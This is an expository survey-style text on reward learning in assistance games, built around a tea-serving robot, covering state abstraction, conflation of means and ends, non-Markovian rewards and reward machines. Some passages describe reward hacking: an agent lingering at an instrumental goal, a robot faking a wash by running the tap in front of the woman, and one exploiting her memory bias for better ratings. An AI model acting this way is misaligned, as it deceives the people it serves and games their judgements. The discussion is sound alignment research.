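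With γ = 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound on the loss is 800ε and no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20. If ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8, or 4 per cent of that maximum. If ε is 0.01, it is at most 8. If ε is 0.025 or more, the bound is at least 20 and gives no information about the loss.

If the planner knows only that rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group differ by at most ε between states in the same group, the bound is much looser. It becomes 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of detailed states. Even for the tea robot's eight states with γ = 0.9, this is 14,600ε against a maximum value of 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0007. However, the planner can measure this ε without first solving the task.

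The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested their groupings on a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of states fell and the policy lost no value, although the bound allows a loss of 16 at 0.02. Above 0.025, further merging made the value drop suddenly. They attribute this to the task being goal-based, because once merging removes a crucial distinction between states, the taxi cannot finish the job and earns nothing. In the randomly generated task, which had many nearly optimal policies, the loss grew smoothly.

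The bound is no use for tea in clean cups. If the woman's rewards are divided by 10 to put them between 0 and 1, and γ is still 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 at 80 °C and 0 at 60 °C. So ε is 0.9 and the bound is 180, although the loss can't exceed 10. The actual loss is zero, because waiting is never the best action. Although a small ε guarantees that a grouping is safe, a large ε doesn't show that the grouping is harmful. To find out whether it is, the robot has to check which decisions it will face, for example whether it will have a cup to wash before the tea goes cold.

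## Carrying a reward from coarse states to detailed ones

The theory of state abstraction studies how to group detailed states while preserving a reward defined on them. The tea robot has the opposite problem, because it has to extend the woman's reward to states that she doesn't distinguish. Her reward is a rule about hot drinks and clean cups, while the robot plans with a temperature, a location and, now that it can see dirt, the condition of the cup.

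The simplest method is lifting, which gives each detailed state the reward of the coarse state it belongs to. With g as the grouping map and R_H as her reward, the lifted reward is

R_L(s, a) = R_H(g(s), a).

Tea in a clean cup on the table gets a reward of 10 at both 60 °C and 80 °C, because both temperatures count as "hot". Averaging R_L over a group gives back R_H whatever the weights, so lifting keeps everything she specified. But averaging a detailed reward and then lifting the result gives every state its group's average, which erases any differences within the group.

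### When the robot's plan beats the woman's own

Any plan on the woman's states can also be used on the robot's states, by taking the same action in every detailed state of a group. The robot's best plan for the lifted reward is therefore at least as good as hers, provided that the robot's model of the dynamics is correct and the lifted reward is what she wants.

The robot's plan can be strictly better than the human's only if hers loses something by treating the detailed states in a group alike. Lifting gives every state in a group the same reward, so the states can differ only in their dynamics. If the dynamics also agree within every group and she plans perfectly, her plan is optimal and the robot can at best match it.

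The dynamics do differ for hot tea in a dirty cup, where washing the cup is worth 8 at 80 °C but −1 at 60 °C. Suppose half the drinks are at 80 °C. The woman plans with "hot", so she washes every time and averages 3.5. The robot washes at 80 °C, gives up on the tea at 60 °C, and averages 4. If she wrongly believed that hot drinks almost always go cold within a minute, she would never wash and would get 0. The robot would then gain 4 over her by using her reward but not her forecast.

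### States the robot treats as equally good

The lifted reward makes the robot indifferent between 60 °C and 80 °C, but the woman may not be. Suppose tea at 60 °C is comfortable and worth 12 to her, while tea at 80 °C scalds her and is worth −8. She usually lets her tea stand, so nine in ten of the hot drinks she has had were at 60 °C. Her reward of 10 for "hot" is the average, 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8. Given a fresh cup at 80 °C, the robot serves it at once, because waiting a minute would reduce the lifted reward from 10 to 9. This scalds her every time, so her actual reward is −8 rather than the lifted reward of 10.

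If she doesn't care which temperature she gets, nothing has gone wrong. If she does care, the robot can ask her about the states that her groups merge, since her reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people's input teaches a robot more about some features than others, and uses targeted explanations to correct the reward.

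The robot could also keep to her habits and serve nine drinks in ten at 60 °C. The lifted reward is right on average whenever the robot visits the states of a group in the same proportions her reward is based on. However, the robot improves on her plan by changing which detailed states occur, so the more it uses its better model, the less informative her average becomes.

Asking may still miss the distinction that matters. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes Hamza, who wants whichever windows are best for birds. He divides the windows into single-pane and double-pane, and picks double-pane because it is slightly safer on average. A visible coating would protect birds far more. Hamza knows this but doesn't consider it when dividing up his options, so the shop sends him any double-pane set in his price range. An assistant that carried his reward for "double-pane"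 over to more detailed states would likewise give coated and uncoated double-pane windows the same reward. It could do better only if it knew that he wanted double panes for the sake of birds.

### Boundaries in states nobody has met

Lifting needs g to assign a group to every detailed state, including states the person has never met. The woman has only had tea between 20 °C and 80 °C. "60 °C or more" and "60 °C to 80 °C" both cover every drink she has ever called hot, but only the first covers tea at 120 °C from a pressurised flask. The robot has a reason to make such tea, because tea at 80 °C stays hot for one more minute and tea at 120 °C stays hot for three, which leaves plenty of time to wash the cup.

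The robot can try to settle the boundary by looking at how other people draw it. Aronowitz reports that people usually agree closely about where one event ends and the next begins, in some cases even across cultures. But French and German speakers differed in an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), in which they watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, and German speakers did not mark these changes. French tends to use a new verb for a change of direction, while German often uses only one verb. The physical description of a scene therefore does not always determine the groups, even for people with closely related languages.

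Alternatively, the robot can treat the boundary as uncertain and average over the candidates:

R(s) = Σ P(g_k) R_H(g_k(s)), summed over the candidate maps g_k.

Carrying a reward from coarse states to detailed ones requires a reward for states that a candidate map leaves out. Suppose the two boundaries are equally likely. If the robot gives 0 to tea that falls outside "60 °C to 80 °C", then tea at 120 °C averages 5 and is worth serving. If it gives −40, the average is −15 and the robot does not serve the tea. The woman's behaviour gives no evidence about which number is right, so the designer has to choose one. A cautious designer could restrict the robot to states she has already experienced, but then it could never offer her anything new, however much she might like it.

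### Means treated as ends

The woman may value a hot drink on the table only because she expects to drink it. Her reward of 10 would then come from the drinking she expects to follow, and lifting that reward to the detailed states would make the drink on the table a goal in itself. A robot could keep collecting the reward by reheating a cup that nobody drinks from.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Lifting a reward for vegetables would rule out the healthier ice cream, even if the assistant, knowing more about nutrition than Alice, could find it.

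They call this error conflation, and define it with r, the person's true reward, and V*, the value of each state under the best policy. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*, with c > 0 and β between 0 and 1, excluding 0.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learned reward is simply the value function.

Their main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", and the person wants the highest average reward per step:

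- The common state has a reward of 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to the instrumental goal.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. Moving leads to the terminal goal, and staying keeps the agent where it is.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy always moves, and it earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the learned reward leads to this worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough.

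With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy earns about 1.1 per step. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8, because the agent there is one step from a reward of 20. Mixing a little of that value into the reward makes staying there attractive, and for β above about 0.13, an agent that maximises r̂ stays at the instrumental goal forever. The terminal goal still has the highest learned reward, but each visit to it is followed by a long wait in the common state.

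Conflation can arise from the usual way of learning rewards. People see two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, and they are assumed to judge each stretch by its total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where the stretch ends. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward produces the worst policy even when M is only a little above 1. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

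Marklund and colleagues cite some evidence from practice, an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) that trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high close to the key. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They name two features that make an environment vulnerable: states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but low reward that it can visit repeatedly. Where these features are missing, treating a means as an end may do little harm.

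A designer can also reward progress without giving the agent an incentive to linger. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Without discounting, an agent gets no bonus for staying put, and its bonuses sum to zero whenever it returns to the state where it started. The tea robot would gain a bonus when a hot drink reaches the table and lose the same amount when the drink goes cold undrunk.

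This works only if the bonus has exactly that form. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on a similar quantity, the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s). Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies, but agents trained on a learned approximation did poorly. It is safer to lift only the reward for what the person wants for its own sake, since the robot can use its own dynamics to work out how to achieve it. The person's behaviour alone often isn't enough to identify that reward, as Alice's choice of vegetables illustrates.

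### Values in the division itself

Lifting puts everything the person values into R_H and treats g as value-neutral. Aronowitz argues that this leaves something out for human beings. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, yet she still divides her days at sunset and plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" An assistant that lifted her stated reward would have no reason to keep the two apart. Aronowitz thinks Masha doesn't care about the separation in one sense but still does in another.

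On the opposing view, a division of possibilities only reflects what someone values. Aronowitz grants that this is true of some artificial agents. Suppose a designer fixes a robot's reward for getting through hedge mazes, then gives the robot whichever state space scores highest on the quality of its plans minus a penalty for the computation it requires. The state space depends entirely on the reward and the circumstances, so it adds nothing to what the robot values.

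Human divisions have other sources, including language and a person's past, and some divisions, such as the line between indoors and outdoors, are common to nearly everyone. Aronowitz concludes that people's divisions carry information about values that their present rewards don't contain, and that this information is systematic enough to count as part of valuing. Updating the divisions every time a person changes their mind would also be laborious and risky, so it makes sense for them to lag behind.

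The evidence is weaker for Masha than for the general point. Aronowitz has found no study that looks for people's past values in their present divisions. She infers the effect from findings that memory stores the boundaries between events and that stored memories can be slow to change. Masha's question about lunch could be a habit that reflects no value. Aronowitz also restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an ideal agent gives an option the same desirability no matter how the agent divides up the possibilities.

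Someone who locates all value in rewards can still treat the way a person divides the world into states as evidence of what that person values. Aronowitz points out that a robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their height, while one that only walks the maze can manage with a floor plan, so an observer could guess each robot's job from its state space. The same inference could mislead when applied to people. An observer might conclude that French speakers care about changes of direction, when they have only learned to describe them with a separate verb.

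If Hamza's values are all in his reward, his division of the windows is a mistake, and an assistant should choose coated glass for him. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve this by changing either how he divides the windows or what he says he cares about, so the assistant has more reason to tell him about the coating than to decide for him. Aronowitz is unsure whether a similar verdict is intuitive for Zaid, who picks up bird-friendly ways of dividing the world from his brother and so gains some reason to start caring about birds.

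### Inferring a reward from someone who groups states

The same mismatch can mislead a robot that learns from the woman's behaviour. Suppose she washes the cup for every hot drink, at 60 °C as well as at 80 °C, and abandons any drink that has gone cold. The robot applies Ng and Russell's condition, that every action she takes must be optimal, to its own detailed states. At 60 °C, washing leaves her with cold tea that she then abandons, so washing is at least as good as giving up only if its reward is 0 or more. The robot therefore rules out her true reward for washing, which is −1.

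A noisy model of choice doesn't rule out the true reward, but it can still lead the robot to the wrong number. Suppose the robot knows her rewards for drinks and has only to estimate r, her reward for washing. She chooses between washing, serving the drink as it is and abandoning it. She follows the Boltzmann model with α = 0.2, using her own groups, in which washing is worth 3.5. She therefore washes about 60 per cent of the time, whatever the temperature. In the robot's model, washing is worth r at 60 °C and r + 9 at 80 °C. The estimate that best fits her behaviour depends on which drinks it has watched:

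| Drinks the robot watches | Best estimate of r (true value −1) |
|---|---|
| Only at 60 °C | 3.5 |
| Only at 80 °C | −5.5 |
| Both, equally often | about −0.6 |

The same woman seems to enjoy or detest washing up, depending on how hot her tea was while the robot watched her. More observation doesn't help, because the estimate settles on these values even with unlimited data.

The robot can avoid the error by calculating the likelihood on her states. It replaces Q(s, a; R) with Q_H(g(s), a), which is computed from her reward and her coarse dynamics. Washing is then worth r + 4.5 at both temperatures, and the estimate is −1 in all three rows. The robot can lift that reward and plan with its own dynamics. But it needs to know how she groups drinks and how quickly she thinks they cool, and people who plan with a simplified task rarely state either.

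*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the assumption that a particular planning or learning procedure produced the behaviour. In principle, such a method could learn from examples that people who wash cups at 60 °C don't enjoy it. The method still assumes one given set of states and dynamics, with only the reward unknown, so the training examples would have to show how people's grouping of those states affects what they do in them.

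### Learning the groups from an expert

If the robot doesn't know the woman's groups, it can try to recover them from what she does. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, ask how many coarse states an agent needs in order to make decisions similar to an expert's. They look for a grouping g that makes the following sum small:

(number of coarse states) + β × (average value lost by the best policy on those states, compared with the expert).

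Here β sets how much the designer cares about performance relative to compression, and is not the degree of conflation. The average weights each state by how often the expert visits it.

They know of no efficient way to minimise this sum, so their algorithm, DIBS, uses a substitute from information theory. It replaces the number of coarse states with entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to say which group the agent is in. It replaces lost value with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the group's action probabilities match the expert's. If the average divergence is at most k, the average loss of value is at most √(2k) times the highest possible value. This bound gives no information once k reaches a half.

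DIBS starts from a random grouping and repeats three steps until almost nothing changes:

1. Move each state to the group that best combines frequent visits with a close match to the expert's actions in that state.
2. Recalculate how often the expert visits each group.
3. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's action probabilities in its states, weighted by visits.

The result is a local optimum, so different random starts can give different groupings.

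Abel and colleagues tested DIBS on an 11 × 11 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. With β = 0, the algorithm merged everything into one state and lost about 0.45 in value. Two states were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's, and from β = 1 upward the policy performed almost identically to the expert. The example they show for β = 1 has four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement. The example for β = 20 has nine, but the policy is no better. They also adapted a version of the method to the Atari game *Breakout*, where the policy stayed below the expert's level.

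Applied to the woman's tea, this approach would group 60 °C with 80 °C, as she does, because she carries clean cups and washes dirty ones at both temperatures. But the algorithm groups states in which the expert acts alike, without using a reward. It would therefore put fresh and stale tea together if she drinks both, and a reward lifted from that group would value them equally. Similarly, in the four-room grid, a reward that is constant within each of four large groups cannot single out the corner the expert is heading for.

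*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) makes the related criticism that the 2019 method's groups do not in general form a bisimulation, so a model built on them can represent the policies it was trained on but cannot plan for new tasks. The 2020 method groups states by learned Q-values instead of by the expert's actions. That would separate fresh tea from stale, but Q-values depend on a reward, which a robot learning from the woman has not yet learned.

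## Rewards that depend on history the AI's state leaves out

The robot's original list of eight states leaves out whether anybody has washed the cup since its last use, so the map g that lifting requires does not exist for "clean". Hot tea is worth 10 to the woman in a clean cup and −5 in a dirty one, but the robot has a single state for both.

Her reward is Markovian on her own states, because they record whether the cup is clean. On the robot's states the same reward is non-Markovian, because it depends on what happened earlier. If the robot saw the washing and the drinking, it can still work out which of her states applies, but only from the history:

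R(s₀, a₀, …, s_t) = R_H(g(s₀, a₀, …, s_t)).

Here g takes a history as its input, so a robot that keeps only the present state s_t discards information required to compute g.

### The robot that never washes a cup

Suppose the woman washed 80 per cent of the cups and tells the robot what each hot drink on the table was worth to her. The robot can assign only one number to "hot drink on the table". The number with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7.

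The robot then takes over making the tea, starting each time with a used cup. For simplicity, washing is now too quick for the tea to cool, and there is no discounting. The robot expects 7 from serving at once and 7 − 1 = 6 from washing first, so it never washes. Every drink it serves is worth −5, whereas washing first would have been worth 9. The estimate of 7 was accurate for cups the woman prepared, but it depended on her habit of washing them.

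A different share of washed cups would not help. If the share is p, the estimated reward for serving is 15p − 5. Above one third, the robot serves unwashed cups and gets −5. Below one third, the estimate is negative, so the robot serves nothing and gets 0. Washing never looks worthwhile, because it reduces the reward by 1 and doesn't change the robot's state.

The designer might try rewarding the act of washing. Let w be that reward and v the reward for serving. Washing once and then serving earns w + v, while serving at once earns v, so the robot will wash only if w is positive. But then washing twice before serving earns even more, 2w + v, so the robot keeps washing, like the vacuum robot that keeps dumping its dirt. Discounting changes the numbers but leads to the same contradiction.

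Even with the correct reward, the robot would do poorly if its policy used only the present state. The state is the same before and after washing, so a deterministic policy either washes forever or never washes. A random policy could wash with probability q at each step and serve otherwise. It would serve a washed cup with probability q and wash q/(1 − q) times on average, for an expected reward of 15q − 5 − q/(1 − q). This is highest when q is about 0.74, where it is only about 3.3. To earn 9, the robot needs to know whether it has already washed the cup.

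### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

In planning research, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that it is usually easy to find states that predict the effects of a robot's actions, but often harder to find states that determine the right reward. Their example was a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. A state that shows only a fresh cup of coffee doesn't show whether anyone requested it.

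In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markovian reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses a task if the discounted totals it produces from the starting state match the set or ranking. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no such reward.

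Their simplest case has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take each action in exactly one state. A version with tea shows why no reward on these states can make exactly those policies optimal. The woman has one cup in the morning and one in the afternoon, wants milk in exactly one of them, and doesn't mind which. The robot's state records only which cup it is making. Let m₁ and m₂ be the extra rewards for adding milk in the morning and in the afternoon. Both must be positive for milk in either cup alone to earn more than no milk. But then milk in both cups earns m₁ + m₂, which is more than milk in either cup alone.

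Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward on grid positions makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

Some failures are harmless, such as a task that distinguishes two policies only by what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Still, inexpressible tasks were not rare when Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in very small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express three classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal"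 tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

A designer can check for the problem in a given environment. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms, based on linear programming, that find a reward for the task or report that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that suits them all.

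### Adding the history to the state

The usual solution is to add the history to the state, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did for "never enter the room". This makes the reward Markovian again, but the number of states grows quickly. With eight states and three actions, there are up to 24¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³, possible histories of ten steps.

Bacchus and colleagues showed how to keep only the relevant part. They attach rewards to statements about the past, written in a temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time) with operators such as "previously" and "since". The woman's "clean" fits this language directly: nobody has used the cup since somebody washed it. Their algorithm then works backwards from each statement to what must have been true one step earlier. For the cup, this gives a rule for updating a single memory variable:

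- if somebody has just washed the cup, it is clean;
- if somebody has just used it, it is not clean;
- otherwise it is whatever it was a step ago.

The robot now has 16 states instead of eight. Washing changes the state, so serving at once is worth −5, washing first is worth 9, and a second wash only loses 1. Bacchus and colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal policy on the expanded states is also optimal for the original problem. The agent only needs to observe the ordinary states as they occur to update its memory.

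The number of states depends on what the person cares about. Suppose she wants a cup that somebody washed within the last ten minutes. The robot has to record the minutes since the last wash, up to ten, which gives 11 values. If she instead wanted a cup that somebody washed exactly ten minutes ago, the robot would have to remember whether there was a wash in each of the last ten minutes, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. Bacchus and colleagues use a reward of this second kind to show that this growth can be unavoidable. Their algorithm can also produce more states than necessary, but a later step can merge the surplus ones, much as Dean and Givan's method finds the coarsest safe grouping.

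Somebody still has to specify which past events matter. Bacchus and colleagues say that building suitable states by hand takes considerable cleverness. Their algorithm removes that work, but only once the designer has written down the reward, which a robot learning what a person wants doesn't have. The robot may also have missed the relevant event, for example if somebody washed the cup before the robot arrived, and then remembering its own history can't help.

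### Reward machines

A reward machine writes the memory and the reward as one small diagram. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the term in 2018. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, define their version by a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a list of events, a rule that gives the next node for each node and event, and a rule that gives the reward. A separate labelling function translates the robot's states and actions into events. For the tea, two nodes are enough:

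| Node | Somebody washes the cup | A hot drink reaches the table | The woman drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (start) | go to Clean, reward −1 | stay, reward −5 | stay, reward 0 |
| Clean | stay, reward −1 | stay, reward 10 | go to Dirty, reward 0 |

To plan, the robot pairs each of its states with each node, which gives the same 16 states as before. Rens and Raskin prove that every policy has the same expected value in this combined model as in the original problem with the reward machine. The combined model is an ordinary MDP, so the robot can plan with standard methods, and the only memory it needs is the current node.

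For a single yes-or-no fact, a reward machine is just the memory variable in another form. It is more useful for tasks with several steps in order. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a treasure hunt. An agent that gets a map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller receives rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180 for the four steps. If it goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it receives 10, 0 and 0. A finite machine can't represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as whether the woman has drunk as many teas as coffees over her lifetime.

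The agent in the treasure hunt can learn the machine by itself, by trying sequences of events and recording the reward after each step. Rens and colleagues assume that it can reset the world and try again. This method also requires the agent to receive the true reward, whereas the robot in an assistance game has to learn it from the woman's behaviour or judgements.

### Learning the memory from scores

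Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn both the memory and the reward from a person's overall scores. A person watches a whole trajectory and gives it one number, G. The model assumes that

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

Here h is a hidden state that starts at a fixed value, δ is the rule that updates it, and the sum runs over all the steps. In the tea example, h is whether the cup is clean, and δ describes how washing and using the cup change h. The learner sees the states, the actions and the total, and has to find the R, δ and starting value that best predict the totals.

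The method uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. At each step it updates the list and predicts a reward, and training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards add up to the person's scores. The recommended version also passes the latest state and action directly to the part that predicts the reward, so the list only has to store what they leave out. When an agent later trains on the learned reward, the network's list is added to the agent's state.

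Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. The one closest to washing a cup is "Key", in which an agent moves around a square and earns a reward for each step in a treasure zone, provided it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The state contains only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the total scores with an average squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the recommended network. The recommended network's lists of numbers fell into separate groups according to whether the agent had the key.

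Agents trained with the learned reward and memory generally performed almost as well as agents that had the true reward and hidden state, and on two tasks they did better. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden state did poorly, as the tea robot would if it had to choose at random whether to wash.

The scores in these experiments came from a program that applied the true reward rather than from people. Early and colleagues partly addressed this by swapping scores between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the recommended network did better than the memoryless one did with perfect scores until at least 30 per cent of its scores were swapped. They acknowledge that people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one, and that they had not yet tested the method on human scores.

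The method can also learn the wrong memory if the trajectories don't vary enough. Suppose every evening in the data has one drink. Washing and then serving scores 9, and serving at once scores −5. These scores fit both the correct rule and a rule under which one wash keeps a cup clean forever. The two rules give different totals only when the woman drinks and the robot serves her again from the same cup without washing it. The correct total for that evening is −1 + 10 − 5 = 4, but the wrong rule gives 19.

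### Learning from comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, use people's comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. In the standard model, the probability of choosing a stretch is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Kim and colleagues replace the total with

Σ w_t · r_t,

where r_t is a reward that depends on everything in the stretch up to step t, and w_t is a weight that depends on the whole stretch. The weights are there because people's judgements respond strongly to remarkable moments. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, calculates both.

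The researchers made the comparisons themselves, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers for each set of data. The largest gains came in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. On a scale where an expert scores 100, agents trained with the transformer's reward averaged 49.35, compared with 20.16 for a Markovian reward, 24.29 for an LSTM like that of Early and colleagues, and 58.79 for the benchmark's own reward. On tasks with a robot arm, the success rate was 74.66 per cent with the transformer's reward, barely above the 72.81 per cent with the Markovian reward.

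It is hard to tell how much of the gain in the mazes comes from the human judgements depending on history. The transformer also did well when a program made the comparisons by adding up Markovian rewards, and Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helped it learn a reward that is easier to follow. A clearer case is a one-legged robot that they trained to do two backflips in one jump. The reward has to track the number of rotations, and an agent with a Markovian reward never learned the double backflip.

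In this design, the learned reward uses only a fixed number of past steps, so if the tea robot washed the cup earlier than that, the wash would have no effect on the reward. The agent's policy in the main experiments also used only the present state. That works if the present state determines the best action, but a robot that could not tell whether it had washed the cup would still earn at most 3.3. Its policy would need the memory as an input, which the method of Early and colleagues provides.

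### Learning a reward machine by asking

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn an explicit machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. Their algorithm, REMAP, adapts a classic method by Dana Angluin for learning finite automata. For the tea, it would work roughly as follows:

1. REMAP asks the woman to compare sequences of events. She prefers "wash, serve" to "serve", so washing matters. She rates "wash, drink, serve" the same as "serve", so drinking undoes the wash.
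2. It treats two sequences as leading to the same node if she rates them equally and continues to do so after every continuation it has tried.
3. It looks for reward numbers that agree with all her answers and builds a complete machine.
4. It asks whether the machine is right. If not, she gives a sequence that the machine gets wrong, together with the correct reward, and REMAP returns to step 1.

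Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP ends with the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n nodes and k possible rewards, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 checks of the fourth kind. The number of comparisons grows polynomially with n and the length of the sequences she gives as corrections. In the machines REMAP learns, each node has its own reward, so the tea machine has four nodes and four possible rewards (−5, −1, 0 and 10) and needs at most seven checks.

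When REMAP asks a teacher to compare two sequences, the answer has to depend only on the reward at the last event, but a person comparing two evenings would probably consider each evening as a whole. Checking a finished machine is also demanding, because the teacher has to find any mistake in it. Hsiung and colleagues offer a version that instead tests the machine on random sequences and produces one that is probably nearly right. In simulations of 14 tasks, with programs as teachers, the version with exact checks always found the correct machine, and the version with random tests found it more often as the number of tests grew.

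REMAP also requires teacher and learner to use the same list of events, and Hsiung and colleagues note that exact checks may be impossible without a common representation. A shared list of events therefore replaces the shared list of states. If the woman distinguishes a rinse from a proper wash and the robot has one event for both, it can't ask about the difference. The other repairs have a similar limit, because each builds its memory from the states, actions or events the robot already records.

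### Is the hidden variable in the cup or in the mind?

Early and colleagues describe two ways to understand the hidden state h. It could be a feature of the world that the person can detect but the AI's state omits, or a psychological feature of the person, such as a mood that depends on what she has seen. They call the choice "a matter of taste" because the mathematical problem is the same in both cases.

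This is correct if R and δ are given and h responds to events without affecting them. Early and colleagues state the second condition explicitly. It holds for someone who watches a recording and scores it, but it fails in most assistance games, where the person acts. If the woman abandons drinks in dirty cups, whether a cup is clean affects where it will be a minute later. This makes the robot's planning problem harder but also gives it more evidence, since an abandoned hot drink suggests a dirty cup.

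The location of h also matters when the robot has to extend δ to events that its data do not contain. Suppose the woman has watched every wash so far. Her scores then fit a rule about the cup, under which washing makes it clean, and a rule about her beliefs, under which the sight of washing makes it clean to her. The robot could also run the tap without washing, which costs only 0.5. The two rules give these totals:

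| What the robot does before serving | Rule about the cup | Rule about her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Washes the cup while she watches | 9 | 9 |
| Washes the cup while she is out | 9 | −6 |
| Only runs the tap while she watches | −5.5 | 9.5 |
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |

If the data contain only the first and last rows, the robot can't tell the rules apart, however much data it has. A robot that adopted the rule about her beliefs would fool her with the tap. A robot that gave each rule some probability would wash the cup in front of her unless it was about 97 per cent sure of the rule about beliefs. It could also ask her whether she would mind a cup that only looked washed, and she would almost certainly say yes.

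Other variables affect the reward only through what the person remembers. If a person gets bored with the same tea two days running, her boredom depends on remembering yesterday's tea, so the robot may serve it again if she has forgotten it.

Early and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the hidden state is a bias in how people judge the past. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate an experience by its best or worst moment and its end, rather than by adding up all its moments. Suppose the woman rates an afternoon by averaging her best cup and her last. She gives a rating of 6 to three cups worth 6 each, and a rating of 10 to three cups worth 1, 1 and 10. Yet the cups in the first afternoon were worth 18 in total to her as she drank them, and those in the second only 12. A robot that maximises her ratings would choose the second afternoon.

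Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise reward with the bias or without it, and leave the answer to others. One reason to maximise her ratings is that they are her own judgement and may guide what she chooses next time. But if the robot gives her worse afternoons to get better ratings, it is exploiting a quirk of her memory, and she would have good reason to complain. In either case the robot has to model the bias, because otherwise it would treat her rating of 6 for three equal cups as a sum and wrongly conclude that each cup was worth 2.

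## When the AI lacks the features the human cares about

If the tea robot didn't see the washing and can't see dirt, it can't compute "clean". To do better, it needs a new feature, which someone has to supply or teach.

### How much a missing feature can matter

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, work out what a learner can lose when rewards are linear. The true reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), as in Abbeel and Ng's method, with w scaled to length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) rather than the features φ(s) themselves. Haug and colleagues call the matrix A the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest.

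Abbeel and Ng's learner does well because it matches the expert's feature totals μ, and the value of a policy is w·μ. A learner with worldview A can match only the totals it sees, so it accepts any policy whose totals μ_L satisfy Aμ_L = Aμ_T, where μ_T are the teacher's totals. The difference d = μ_T − μ_L then satisfies Ad = 0, so the learner cannot see it. But the learner falls short of the teacher by w·d in true reward, which need not be zero.

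The woman's reward for served tea fits this form. It is −5 for each hot drink on the table, plus 15 if its cup is clean. Suppose she serves ten hot drinks in clean cups, for a total of 100, and the robot sees only the number of hot drinks. If the robot serves ten hot drinks in dirty cups, it has matched her perfectly as far as it can see, but the total is −50.

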